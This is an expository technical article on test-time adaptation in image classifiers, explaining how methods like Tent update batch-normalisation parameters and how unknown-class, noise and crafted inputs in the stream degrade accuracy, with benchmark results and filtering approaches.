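# Screening unwanted inputs when a vision model adapts during deployment

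## How a deployed vision model updates itself on the images it receives

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model during deployment, using only the unlabelled inputs it receives to classify. In image recognition, it is meant to keep a classifier accurate when the appearance of images changes because of bad weather, a new camera or a blurred lens. The system adjusts a small part of the model to fit the incoming images, then uses the adjusted model to classify the next ones. An unwanted image in the stream (the sequence of inputs the model receives) can therefore change how the model treats all the others. Researchers have proposed many filters, which are rules for deciding which inputs may contribute to an update.

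Suppose a car's camera feeds a classifier trained on clear-weather pictures of vehicles, pedestrians and road signs. When the car drives into fog, adapting to the fog can help the classifier keep recognising pedestrians. Then a fallen leaf covers the lens, and for a while the pictures contain no object to classify. Later, a flamingo stands in the road. The classifier has no class for flamingos, but it still divides a total probability of 100% among the classes it has. A model that updates on every image adapts to the leaf and the flamingo as well as to the fog. *SoTTA* (Gong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses the leaf and the flamingo as examples of inputs that real streams contain but most tests of adaptation leave out.

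### Why fog lowers accuracy

Fog is a case of covariate shift: the images change, but the classes and their meaning do not. If $x$ is an image, $y$ its class, $S$ the training data and $T$ the data in deployment, then

$$P_S(x) \neq P_T(x), \qquad P_S(y \mid x) = P_T(y \mid x).$$

Other shifts violate the second condition. In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) give the example of a road surface whose visible features correspond to "safe" in dry weather and "unsafe" in wet weather. Most of the methods in their survey address only covariate shift.

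A source model, which is the model as trained and before any adaptation, loses accuracy under covariate shift partly because of a component called batch normalisation. Most convolutional image classifiers contain many such layers. Each one takes the activations $z$ in a channel (one of the layer's feature maps), subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ that the network learned in training:

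$$\bar{z} = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad z' = \gamma \bar{z} + \beta.$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch of images, but a conventional deployed model uses fixed values that summarise the whole training set. Suppose a channel had mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on clear-weather pictures, and fog changes both to 0.5. An activation of 1 is then high for a foggy image, and the layer would turn it into +1 if it used values computed from foggy images. With the old values, the layer instead produces −1, which is well below average, and every later layer works from that wrong number.

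Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested how much of the loss this accounts for. They took a ResNet-50, a widely used network, and replaced its stored means and variances with ones computed from the degraded images, without changing any learned weights. Accuracy on a standard set of degraded pictures rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. About eight images were enough to beat the unadapted model, and the gain levelled off at 16 to 32. When they blended the new statistics with the stored ones, even a single image helped. But the replacement made results slightly worse for the largest network they tried, which had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures.

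### One adaptation step

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a second adjustment on top of the new statistics, and their procedure is the base on which many later methods build. It runs once for every batch:

1. A batch of unlabelled images arrives, often 64 or 200 of them.
2. The images pass through the network. Each batch-normalisation layer in turn computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from this batch and uses them in place of the training values.
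3. The last layer produces a raw score $s_c$ for each class $c$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the largest of these is the model's confidence:
$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \max_c p_c.$$
The system returns the most probable class as its prediction.
4. The system computes the entropy of each prediction, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and averages it over the batch:
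$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$
5. It changes the scales and shifts by a small step, of size $\alpha$, in the direction that lowers the entropy:
$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \alpha \frac{\partial H}{\partial \gamma}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \alpha \frac{\partial H}{\partial \beta}.$$

(The diagram in *Tent* prints a plus sign in the last step. Since the method minimises entropy, the minus sign is the right one, and Maharana and colleagues write the rule that way.)

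With three classes, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.11. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of about 0.90, and an even three-way split has the maximum, about 1.10. Entropy minimisation therefore pushes the model towards predictions like the first, but the formula does not use the true class. The case for minimising entropy is a correlation that Wang and colleagues measured on degraded images: predictions with lower entropy were more often right, and heavier degradation went with higher entropy. Where that correlation fails, the update makes the model more confident in wrong predictions.

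For a single image, the objective can be met trivially by putting all the probability on whichever class already leads. *Tent* counters this by making the whole batch share the same adjustable parameters. It adjusts only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of a network's parameters, and keeps the rest fixed because they hold the only information about the training data that the deployed system still has.

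Other methods use pseudo-labels instead of entropy. They train the model on its own predictions as if these were true labels, using either the top class ("hard" labels) or the full set of probabilities ("soft" labels).

By default, *Tent* predicts at step 3, before updating $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so each update affects only later batches. An image can affect predictions for other images in its batch through the means and variances, and for all later images through the updated parameters. Some implementations update the parameters before predicting, so the update also affects the current batch. An ordinary classifier treats each image independently, so one image doesn't affect the prediction for another.

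In tests reported by Gong and colleagues, where every input was a known-class image, the source model correctly classified 74.1% of small photographs with heavy artificial fog. Recomputing the statistics raised this to 85.4%, and the full *Tent* procedure raised it to 86.0%. Accuracy rose from 33.9% to 86.9% on pictures with severely altered contrast, but fell from 91.5% to 91.1% on pictures with altered brightness, which had barely affected the source model. Across 15 kinds of degradation, the source model averaged 57.7%, recomputed statistics 78.4% and *Tent* 81.0%, so most of the improvement came from the statistics.

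Adaptation can also fail on images that all belong to the trained classes. Wang and colleagues took a network trained on handwritten digits and tested it on photographed house numbers. *Tent* raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. Maharana and colleagues point out that consecutive frames from a real camera tend to show the same few kinds of object, which biases the batch statistics even when the weather is constant.

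### Which inputs are unwanted

Most adaptation research has assumed that every image the model receives belongs to one of the classes it was trained on. Gong and colleagues dropped that assumption and tested four kinds of input that the model should not use to update itself.

- Similar unknown classes are images of things outside the trained classes that resemble things inside them. A classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle might receive a photograph of some other animal.
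- Dissimilar unknown classes differ in subject and in general appearance, such as handwritten digits sent to that same classifier.
- Pure noise has no content at all. Gong and colleagues used images in which every pixel is random.
- Crafted inputs are images that someone has altered on purpose so that adapting to them harms predictions on other images.

The last group differs from the better-known adversarial example, an image altered so that the classifier mislabels that same image. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes attackers who submit a few altered images to spoil the results for other users, whose images they do not alter. These attackers need no access to the training data.

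All four are unwanted inputs, which Gong and colleagues call "noisy samples". A benign input is an image of a trained class that nobody has tampered with, however poor its quality. The leaf on the lens comes closest to pure noise, because once it hides the scene no class is correct. Frost on the lens, however, is one of the standard test degradations, because the object behind the ice crystals still has a correct class.

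Many papers describe unwanted inputs as "out-of-distribution", or OOD, and the term causes confusion here. Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, trace this to two research traditions. In work on detecting unfamiliar inputs, "out" means outside the trained classes. In work on robustness, it means outside the familiar range of appearances. Gao and colleagues separate the two, which gives four types of image (the prefix "cs" stands for "covariate-shifted"):

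| | Familiar appearance | Shifted appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained class | Pedestrian in clear weather (ID) | Pedestrian in fog (csID) |
| Untrained class | Flamingo in clear weather (OOD) | Flamingo in fog (csOOD) |

Adaptation is meant for images like the pedestrian in fog. A filter that rejected everything unlike the training data would discard that image along with the flamingo, and the model would never adapt. The filter has to respond to the class and ignore the weather, which is hard because both change the network's activations. "Known-class" and "unknown-class" are safer names for the two rows of the table than "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution", which are still used inconsistently. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) labels the foggy pedestrian "in-distribution", although a robustness researcher would call it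 out-of-distribution.

### The test images

Nearly all the experiments use three collections of artificially degraded photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, ran such images through 15 corruption programs and added "-C" to the names of the resulting sets. The corruptions fall into four groups:

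- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which imitate low light, the graininess of light itself and bit errors;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each has five levels of severity. Adaptation studies mostly use the fifth and worst, which explains some gaps between published figures. Schneider and colleagues measured 39.2% for an unadapted ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, averaged over all five levels, while Li and Shelhamer found 18.2% for a ResNet-50 at level five.

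The corruptions are synthetic, so a good score on "fog" shows only that a model handles simulated fog. Some tests use real weather. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022), for example, used driving footage recorded in fog, rain and snow and at night, but the task was to label every region of a scene, and the images contained no new classes.

To imitate a stream with strangers in it, experimenters mix a second dataset into the first:

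| Known-class images | Similar unknown classes | Dissimilar unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers), MNIST (handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet | SVHN, MNIST |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet-O, CIFAR-100 | Textures, MNIST |

ImageNet-O contains images of objects that are outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes but resemble objects in them, such as garlic bread, which looks like a hot dog. Textures contains images of surfaces like cracked mud and veined leaves. Any of the three mixtures can also include random noise and crafted images.

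The difficulty of the test depends partly on how the unknown-class images are corrupted and how many are mixed in. Gao and colleagues apply the same corruption to them as to the known-class images, which yields sets such as SVHN-C. They argue that a foggy camera affects every image it takes, and that the shared corruption makes the two groups harder to tell apart. Half the images in a typical test stream are unwanted, far more than most cameras would receive, and they are usually spread evenly over the batches. Li and Shelhamer object that unwanted images may come in bursts in real use, and they vary both the proportion and the timing.

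These datasets are still standard. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports results on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, and *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) pairs ImageNet-C with six sets of unknown-class images.

### How researchers score the results

An adapted model must classify known-class images correctly and give unknown-class images lower scores than known-class ones, so that a threshold can reject them. The score may be the confidence, the negative entropy, or another quantity computed from the model's outputs. Four measures are in common use, and all four can be calculated from a stream of eight images.

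Suppose the model assigns confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 to four known-class images and classifies all but the third correctly. It assigns 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30 to four unknown-class images.

**Accuracy on known classes** is the share of known-class images that the model labels correctly, here three out of four, or 75%. Images from unknown classes are not counted, but they may have lowered this accuracy by affecting the model's updates.

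**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random known-class image scores higher than a random unknown-class one. In the example, the four known-class images score higher than 4, 4, 3 and 2 of the four unknown-class images. That is 13 of 16 pairs, so AUROC is 81%. Guessing would give 50%.

**FPR95** is the share of unknown-class images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known-class images, so lower is better. With only four known-class images, the threshold has to drop to 0.50 to accept them all. Two of the four unknown-class images are then accepted too, giving an FPR95 of 50%. A few low-confidence predictions on known-class images can greatly worsen this figure, because the threshold must be low enough to accept nearly all known-class images.

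**OSCR** (open-set classification rate) combines the two jobs. AUROC gives full credit to the third image, which scored fairly high but got the wrong label, a weakness that *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) gives as a reason for preferring OSCR. The measure comes from *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018). For each threshold, one computes the share of known-class images that are both above it and correctly labelled (the correct classification rate, CCR) and the share of unknown-class images above it (the false positive rate, FPR). OSCR is the area under the curve that results:

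$$\text{OSCR} = \int_0^1 \text{CCR}(\text{FPR}) \, d\text{FPR}.$$

OSCR counts only the pairs that a correctly labelled image wins. That removes the third image's three wins and leaves 10/16, or 62.5%. OSCR can never exceed the accuracy.

On real data, the four metrics can differ widely for the same model. The source model that Gao and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10-C mixed with SVHN-C had an accuracy of 81.7%, an AUROC of 77.9% and an OSCR of 68.4%, which sound tolerable. But its FPR95 was 79.5%, meaning that a threshold that kept nearly all the known-class images would also have let in about four out of five house numbers.

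### Whether the model starts afresh

Test results also depend on whether experimenters restore the source model each time the corruption changes. Early studies did, so a model that had adapted to fog was reset before it adapted to snow. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* introduced a harder protocol, in which the model adapts to all the corruptions in sequence without a reset.

Whether the model is reset between corruptions can determine whether *Tent* appears to help or hurt. With CIFAR-10-C and SVHN-C in equal parts, Gao and colleagues never reset the model, and *Tent* reached 79.4% accuracy with an AUROC of 65.4%. Li and Shelhamer reset it between corruptions and found 85.3% and 70.0%. The source models in both studies had almost identical accuracy, 81.7%, so *Tent* was worse than no adaptation in the first study and better in the second. Differences in tuning may account for part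 of the gap. On ImageNet-C, Li and Shelhamer did not reset the model, and *Tent* fell to 9.6%, against 18.2% for the source model, even with no unknown-class images in the stream. A low score in that setting is therefore weak evidence that unknown-class images do harm.

Resetting at each change of corruption requires knowing when the change happens, and a camera on the road gets no such signal. Adapting indefinitely can also fail. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested leading methods on very long streams of gradually changing corruptions, and all but one eventually did worse than a model that never adapts. Restoring the source model at regular intervals matched or beat them. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues against this approach because accuracy drops sharply just after every reset and no single interval is likely to suit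 all streams. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) instead resets the model when its predictions show signs of drift, which gained two to three percentage points over the fixed schedule on streams of a million images.

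## How unwanted inputs damage the model, and why the damage can grow

An unwanted image can spoil the predictions for other images through the batch statistics and through the parameter update. Wu and colleagues described both mechanisms in the context of attacks, and Gao and colleagues attributed the harm from ordinary unknown objects to the same two causes.

The two effects last for different lengths of time. With *Tent*, a flamingo distorts the normalisation only of the other images in its batch, because the statistics are recomputed for the next one. But its effect on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ stays in the model until later updates happen to undo it or someone restores the source model. Some methods replace the per-batch statistics with a running average, which dilutes a bad batch but prolongs its effect. If each new batch counts for 5% of the average, a bad one still counts for about 3% ten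 batches later.

### Damage through the batch statistics

As a simplified example, suppose one channel of one layer processes a batch of ten images, and each image produces a single activation. Eight images are benign, with activations of −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 0.94. The other two images are unwanted, and both produce an activation of 10, which raises the batch's mean to 2 and its standard deviation to 4.09.

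| Benign activation | Normalised without the outliers | Normalised with them |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1.60 | −0.86 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.49 |
| 1 | 1.07 | −0.24 |
| 1.5 | 1.60 | −0.12 |

An activation that was well above average now counts as below average. The benign values also lie much closer together, within a range of 0.73 instead of 3.21. In many networks the next operation sets every negative number to zero. If the layer's scale is 1 and its shift is 0, this channel then outputs zero for all eight benign images, and later layers can't use it to tell them apart.

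The general rule follows from the formula for the variance of a mixture. If a share $k$ of the activations is unwanted, and the subscripts $b$ and $u$ stand for benign and unwanted, then

$$\mu = (1-k)\mu_b + k\mu_u, \qquad \sigma^2 = (1-k)\sigma_b^2 + k\sigma_u^2 + k(1-k)(\mu_u - \mu_b)^2.$$

In the example, the last term supplies 16 of the total variance of 16.7. This term grows with the square of the distance between the two groups, so unwanted images that activate the network much as benign ones do have little effect, while even a few very different images can do harm. Two activations of 10 in a batch of 200, with the other 198 spread like the eight above, would reduce the normalised value of a benign activation of 1 from 1.07 to 0.66. The error also spreads to later layers, because each layer computes its statistics from the previous layer's output.

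A filter that only keeps the flamingo out of the gradient doesn't prevent this damage, because the flamingo has already gone through the network with the rest of its batch before the filter can check its prediction. To protect the other images, the system has to recompute the statistics without the flamingo or take them from another source.

Statistics recomputed from batches that contain unknown objects can still work better than the stored ones. When house numbers with the same corruption as the known-class images made up half of every batch, Gao and colleagues found that recomputing the statistics raised accuracy from 81.7% to 84.2% and AUROC from 77.9% to 80.4%. This is likely because a foggy image of an unknown object, such as a flamingo, still produces activations that carry some information about how fog affects the channel.

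### Damage through the parameter update

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "pedestrian" and "road sign", and let $z$ be the gap between their raw scores. The probability of "pedestrian" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. To see what entropy minimisation does to the gap, differentiate the entropy in two steps:

$$\frac{dH}{dp} = \log\frac{1-p}{p} = -z, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p).$$

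The update goes downhill in entropy, so it pushes $z$ up with strength $z\,p(1-p)$.

| Probability of the leading class | Gap $z$ | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 0.82 | 1.52 | 0.22 (near the peak) |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.05 |

A positive gap grows and a negative gap becomes more negative, so the update always favours the class that already leads, whether or not it is correct. Up to a probability of about 0.82, a larger lead also makes the next push stronger, which creates the feedback. Suppose the same image came back repeatedly and each update moved $z$ by exactly the strength of the push. Ten updates would then raise the probability of "pedestrian" from 0.60 to 0.90, or lower it from 0.40 to 0.10. The push fades only once the model is nearly certain.

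For a flamingo, neither answer is right. This would matter less if the update changed only the model's opinion of flamingos, but the adjustable parameters $\theta$ serve every image. After one step of size $\alpha$ on image $x$, the gap for another image $x'$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta z(x') \approx \alpha \; z\,p(1-p) \; \nabla_\theta z(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta z(x'),$$

where $z$ and $p$ belong to $x$. The dot product is large when the two images' scores respond to the parameters in the same way. Suppose the model leans towards "road sign" for the flamingo, and a pedestrian in fog happens to respond to the parameters much as the flamingo does. The update then moves the pedestrian towards "road sign" too. If the model was only barely right about the pedestrian, the prediction flips, and from then on the pedestrian's own gradient pushes the wrong way as well.

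The dot product of two images' gradients can also be negative or close to zero, and then updates from other images limit the model's confidence in a wrong guess. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2023) compared the gradients of images to which the model had given the same label. Gradients from correctly labelled images pointed in similar directions, and gradients from wrongly labelled images agreed with them less. As *Tent* ran through CIFAR-10-C fifty times, the model lost confidence in its original label for more and more images, although each image's own gradient was pushing that confidence up. A growing share of these were images that the model had got wrong. But this protection depends on correct predictions dominating the updates. It weakens when half the stream consists of unwanted images, especially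 if they all push the model in the same direction. Gong and colleagues found that pure-noise images tend to do so, as the source model assigned them disproportionately to a few classes.

With more than two classes, the push on the score of class $c$ is $p_c(\log p_c + H)$. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give pushes of +0.23, −0.09 and −0.14, so the leading class gains and the other two lose. *CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) proves that the leading score always gets the largest push, and derives the consequences for vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing its features with those of a written description of each class. Corruption makes the features of different images more alike, so the same class can have the highest score for every image in a batch. The average probability of that class is then at least $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the batch's mean entropy. Reducing $L$ to 0.1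 therefore raises this average to at least 90%. Kang and Guo saw this kind of collapse on nearly all of the seven models they tested, using streams that contained only corrupted images of known classes.

So ordinary mistakes can sustain the feedback, and unwanted images add more mistakes. Yang, Chen and Huang (2026) add in *Back to Source* that severe corruption pushes known and unknown objects into the same region of feature space. Unknown objects then look more like members of the trained classes, so a filter has less information to tell them apart. Entropy also falls if the network just lengthens its feature vectors, since that widens every gap between scores without changing any labels.

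### Measured losses when half the stream is unwanted

In 2023, before testing their own remedy, Gong and colleagues measured how much accuracy existing methods lost on contaminated streams. For each of 15 corruptions at the highest severity, they shuffled 10,000 corrupted images from known classes with 10,000 uncorrupted, unwanted images from unknown classes. They fed the mix to a small network, a ResNet-18, in batches of 64. Each figure is the accuracy on known classes, averaged over the 15 corruptions and three runs.

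| Accuracy (%) | No unwanted images | Similar unknown classes | Dissimilar unknown classes | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, source model | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C, recomputed statistics only | 78.4 | 76.6 | 75.2 | 54.8 |
| CIFAR-10-C, *Tent* | 81.0 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 52.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C, source model | 33.2 | 33.2 | 33.2 | 33.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C, recomputed statistics only | 53.7 | 50.8 | 46.8 | 28.3 |
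| CIFAR-100-C, *Tent* | 59.5 | 46.4 | 40.0 | 20.0 |

With pure noise in the stream, *Tent* did worse on both datasets than a model that never adapts. Much of the damage comes from recomputing the normalization statistics. On CIFAR-10-C, a model that only recomputed them lost 23.6 points, while the full *Tent* procedure lost 28.9. On CIFAR-100-C the losses were 25.4 and 39.5 points, so the parameter updates seem to account for more of the damage there. Subtracting one loss from the other doesn't isolate the effect of the updates, though, because *Tent* computes its gradients from activations that the bad statistics have already distorted.

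With unknown classes on CIFAR-10-C, by contrast, most of the harm came through the parameters. The statistics-only method lost 1.8 points of accuracy when the unknown classes resembled the trained ones and 3.2 when they didn't, while *Tent* lost 6.7 and 9.8. *Tent*'s updates added 2.6 points to the accuracy of recomputed statistics when the stream was clean, but lowered it by between 2.3 and 4.0 points in each of the contaminated CIFAR-10-C streams in the table. *Tent* was still far more accurate among unknown objects than the source model, whose accuracy was only 57.7%.

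The effect of adaptation varied widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. With noise images in the stream, *Tent* was more accurate than the source model on five of the 15 corruptions and less accurate on the other ten. It classified 49.5% of foggy pictures correctly, compared with 74.1% for the source model, but on pictures with added Gaussian noise it raised accuracy from 26.0% to 54.0%. Adapting on a contaminated stream can therefore still improve accuracy when the source model performs badly enough.

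Gong and colleagues ran six other existing methods on the same streams. For CIFAR-10-C with pure noise, the results were:

| Method | What it changes | Clean stream (%) | With noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels | Scales and shifts, trained on the model's own labels | 78.5 | 51.8 |
| CoTTA | Weights, guided by a slowly changing copy of the model | 82.2 | 54.8 |
| EATA | Scales and shifts, skipping high-entropy images | 82.4 | 36.0 |
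| SAR | As EATA, with updates that resist large gradients | 78.3 | 58.3 |
| RoTTA | Scales and shifts, using a class-balanced memory and slowly averaged statistics | 75.5 | 73.6 |
| LAME | Output probabilities only | 55.9 | 54.9 |

LAME is a useful control because it changes neither the statistics nor the parameters, and it lost one point to noise. RoTTA lost only 1.9 points, although it gave up some accuracy on the clean stream. EATA had the best result in the table on the clean stream and the worst on the contaminated one, but its settings may explain this. It used a step size five times *Tent*'s, and on CIFAR-100-C it reached only 23.5% on a clean stream, well below the source model.

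The ImageNet-C results can't separate the two causes, because the figures for *Tent* and for recomputed statistics are identical in every column, including the standard deviations. With pure noise, both fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, below the source model's 14.6%.

Noise was again especially harmful in later tests, but the additional harm from parameter updates varied. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports a known-class accuracy on CIFAR-100-C with noise of 25.3% for the source model, 21.2% with recomputed statistics and 24.5% with *Tent*, so the updates recovered most of the accuracy lost by recomputing the statistics. With handwritten digits or house numbers in place of noise, both adapting methods were more accurate than the source model. Li and Shelhamer used a larger network, bigger batches and unknown-class images with the same corruption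 as the known ones. They found that *Tent* lost 0.7 points on CIFAR-10-C with similar unknown classes and 2.7 with dissimilar ones, well under half of what Gong and colleagues measured in each case. Dissimilar classes did more harm in both studies, but a loss of 7 or 10 points is not a fixed effect of adapting with unknown classes present.

### Updates without shared statistics

Some networks have no batch statistics to corrupt. CLIP, a vision-language model, can use an image encoder that normalises each image by its own activations, so one image can affect another only through the parameters. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, ran *Tent* on this kind of encoder, with uncorrupted CIFAR-10 pictures as the known classes. They mixed in one of four sets of unwanted images: house numbers, textures or one of two collections of scenes.

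They compared three ways of choosing images for the updates: using only images that truly belonged to a known class, using images that passed a confidence threshold, and using every image. The first requires labels that no deployed system has. The figures below are averages over the four mixtures. A known-class image counts as correct only if the model accepts it and labels it correctly.

| Images used for updates | Known-class images correct (%) | Unwanted images rejected (%) |
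|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 91.1 |
| Known-class images only | 90.3 | 88.8 |
| Images that passed the filter | 88.7 | 70.2 |
| All images | 84.8 | 59.9 |

Updating on every input left the model slightly more accurate on its known classes than not updating at all, so a test of known-class accuracy alone would have shown a small improvement. But the model became much worse at recognising images that belonged to none of its classes. When the stream included house numbers, the share of them it rejected fell from 98.4% to 43.1%, and filtering raised that only to 52.9%. This fits the two-class example, in which each update on a house number makes the model more confident about that image, because the filter measured confidence.

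Cao and colleagues traced the gradients to find out why the filter had failed. Early on, it caught nearly all the house numbers, but the few that got through had much larger gradients than the known-class images, often by a factor of ten. Similarly, in the two-class example, an image at 0.82 has a gradient almost five times as large as one at 0.99. After some updates on these few house numbers, the model began to give house numbers in general higher scores. The filter relied on scores from the model it was supposed to protect, so more of them passed. Eventually the model was confident about nearly all of them, their gradients shrank, and the filter could hardly tell the two groups apart.

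They also tested TPT, which adjusts the text description instead of the encoder and resets for every image, so its changes can't accumulate. When TPT used all images, its combined score (the harmonic mean of the two accuracies) was 5.6 points below the unadapted model's, while *Tent*'s was 17.1 points below. This suggests that accumulation matters, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how much.

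### Whether the damage grows over time

Most of the numbers from Gong and colleagues are averages over a whole stream, so a low one could mean that accuracy dropped at once and stayed low, or that it kept falling. With recomputed statistics, nothing passes from one batch to the next, so the 23.6-point accuracy loss from noise on CIFAR-10-C can't have built up over the stream.

For entropy minimisation, Gong and colleagues plotted results over time for one stream, half of it pure noise. The gradients from the noise images shrank quickly, and the running accuracy on the benign images fell. Since running accuracy is an average over everything so far, it can fall only if recent batches did worse than earlier ones. The shrinking gradients mean that the model has finished adapting to the noise, not that it has recovered, because the altered parameters remain. This is some evidence that damage grows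 within about 300 batches, but it covers only one kind of unwanted input and does not show what happens afterwards.

Lee and colleagues ran much longer tests, repeating a sequence of all 15 corruptions 50 times without resetting the model. In the contaminated version, images of house numbers with the same corruption made up half of each batch.

| Error rate (%) | Source model | Recomputed statistics | *Tent*, 1 round | *Tent*, 50 rounds |
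|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, known classes only | 18.3 | 14.5 | 12.6 | 45.8 |
| CIFAR-10-C, half unknown | 18.3 | 15.7 | 27.8 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C, known classes only | 46.8 | 39.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C, half unknown | 46.8 | 42.7 | 45.3 | 85.2 |

The error with recomputed statistics was the same after 50 rounds as after one, as expected. *Tent*'s error grew in every row. On CIFAR-10-C it reached 85.2%, close to the 90% expected from random guessing, but it also more than tripled when the stream contained no unknown objects, so they can't be the sole cause. The evidence that unknown objects cause damage is stronger on CIFAR-100-C, where *Tent* still beat the source model after 50 clean rounds and collapsed only when the stream was contaminated. These are the best data on compounding, though the test repeated the same images 50 times, which wouldn't happen with a real camera.

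How fast the damage grows depends heavily on the size of the updates. On TinyImageNet-C, a collection of small corrupted pictures in 200 classes, Lee and colleagues found an error of 99.5% for *Tent* with a step size of 0.005 and 63.8% with 0.0001, compared with 76.7% for the source model. The step size thus determined whether *Tent* was useless or clearly better than no adaptation, and an operator has to choose it without labels.

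They also adapted a model trained on German street scenes to label every pixel. Street footage naturally contains objects that the training labels did not cover, such as traffic cones. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, out of 100. On real photographs from one driving collection, *Tent* scored 48.9 in the first round and 47.6 in the tenth, still above the source model's 43.5. On photographs from another collection, it fell from 57.9 to 53.4, just below the source model. On scenes from a video game, it fell from 48.1 to 17.9. Scores declined much more slowly on the real street photographs than on the half-contaminated benchmarks.

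Short tests can miss the problem. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) ran *Tent* on 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C without a reset and found no collapse. This is compatible with the results of Lee and colleagues, because the 2026 stream had corruptions but no unknown objects, and 256 batches is about a third of one clean round in their tests, where *Tent* was also still doing well.

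Li and Shelhamer found that individual updates on ImageNet-C reduced the loss on unknown-class images by 0.018 on average, compared with 0.0035 for known-class images. This suggests that the model's predictions were becoming confident faster on unknown classes than on known ones. However, the changes varied too much from case to case, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.26, to measure how fast the damage builds.

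A common precaution is to train the model (the "student") on labels from a second copy (the "teacher"), whose weights are a slow average of the student's. The averaging reduces the effect of any single batch. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* tested this on very long streams and found that it only delays the accumulation of errors. The student's errors gradually enter the average and return to the student through the teacher's labels, and accuracy can still fall below that of the source model.

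## Filters based on the model's own confidence

If averaging the weights only delays the damage, the alternative is to keep unwanted images out of the updates. The simplest filters use the model's confidence or the entropy of its prediction, both of which are already available for every image. EATA, SAR and RoTTA all use one of these measures, as does *SoTTA*, which Gong and colleagues designed for contaminated streams.

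### Why ordinary detectors do not transfer

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs already existed for ordinary classifiers. A typical one computes a score for each image and rejects the image if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Its designer picks the threshold beforehand, using labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar images. The threshold works if images of known classes look the same in deployment as in training and the model stays the same.

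A fixed confidence threshold can fail during test-time adaptation because both the inputs and the model change. A threshold that suits pedestrians in clear weather may reject most of them in fog. Each update also changes the model's confidence scores, so a threshold that initially separates pedestrians from flamingos may later stop doing so.

Gong and colleagues used ODIN, a well-known detector, to screen inputs for existing adaptation methods. ODIN divides the raw scores by a large number before applying the softmax, so with ten classes the confidences lie only slightly above 0.1. They searched for the best threshold between 0.1 and 0.12 in steps of a millionth, using the test labels, which no deployed system has. The search took more than 20,000 times as long as the adaptation. Even with the labels, Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with pure noise as the unwanted input rose only from 54.4%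 to 56.2%. EATA gained the most, from 36.0% to 50.8%, but remained below the 57.7% of a model that never adapts. They report an average gain of 0.3 points, but the entries in their table give an average of about 0.7, or 0.3 without EATA.

### Entropy thresholds in EATA and SAR

EATA comes from *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022) and aims to save computation as well as accuracy, since every image left out of the update saves a gradient calculation. An image $x$ must pass two checks. The entropy $H(x)$ of its prediction must be below a threshold $E_0$, and its vector of class probabilities $p(x)$ must differ enough from $m$, a moving average of recent predictions. Images that pass both receive a weight, and all others count for nothing:

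$$S(x) = \begin{cases} e^{\,E_0 - H(x)} & \text{if } H(x) < E_0 \text{ and } \cos(p(x), m) < \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

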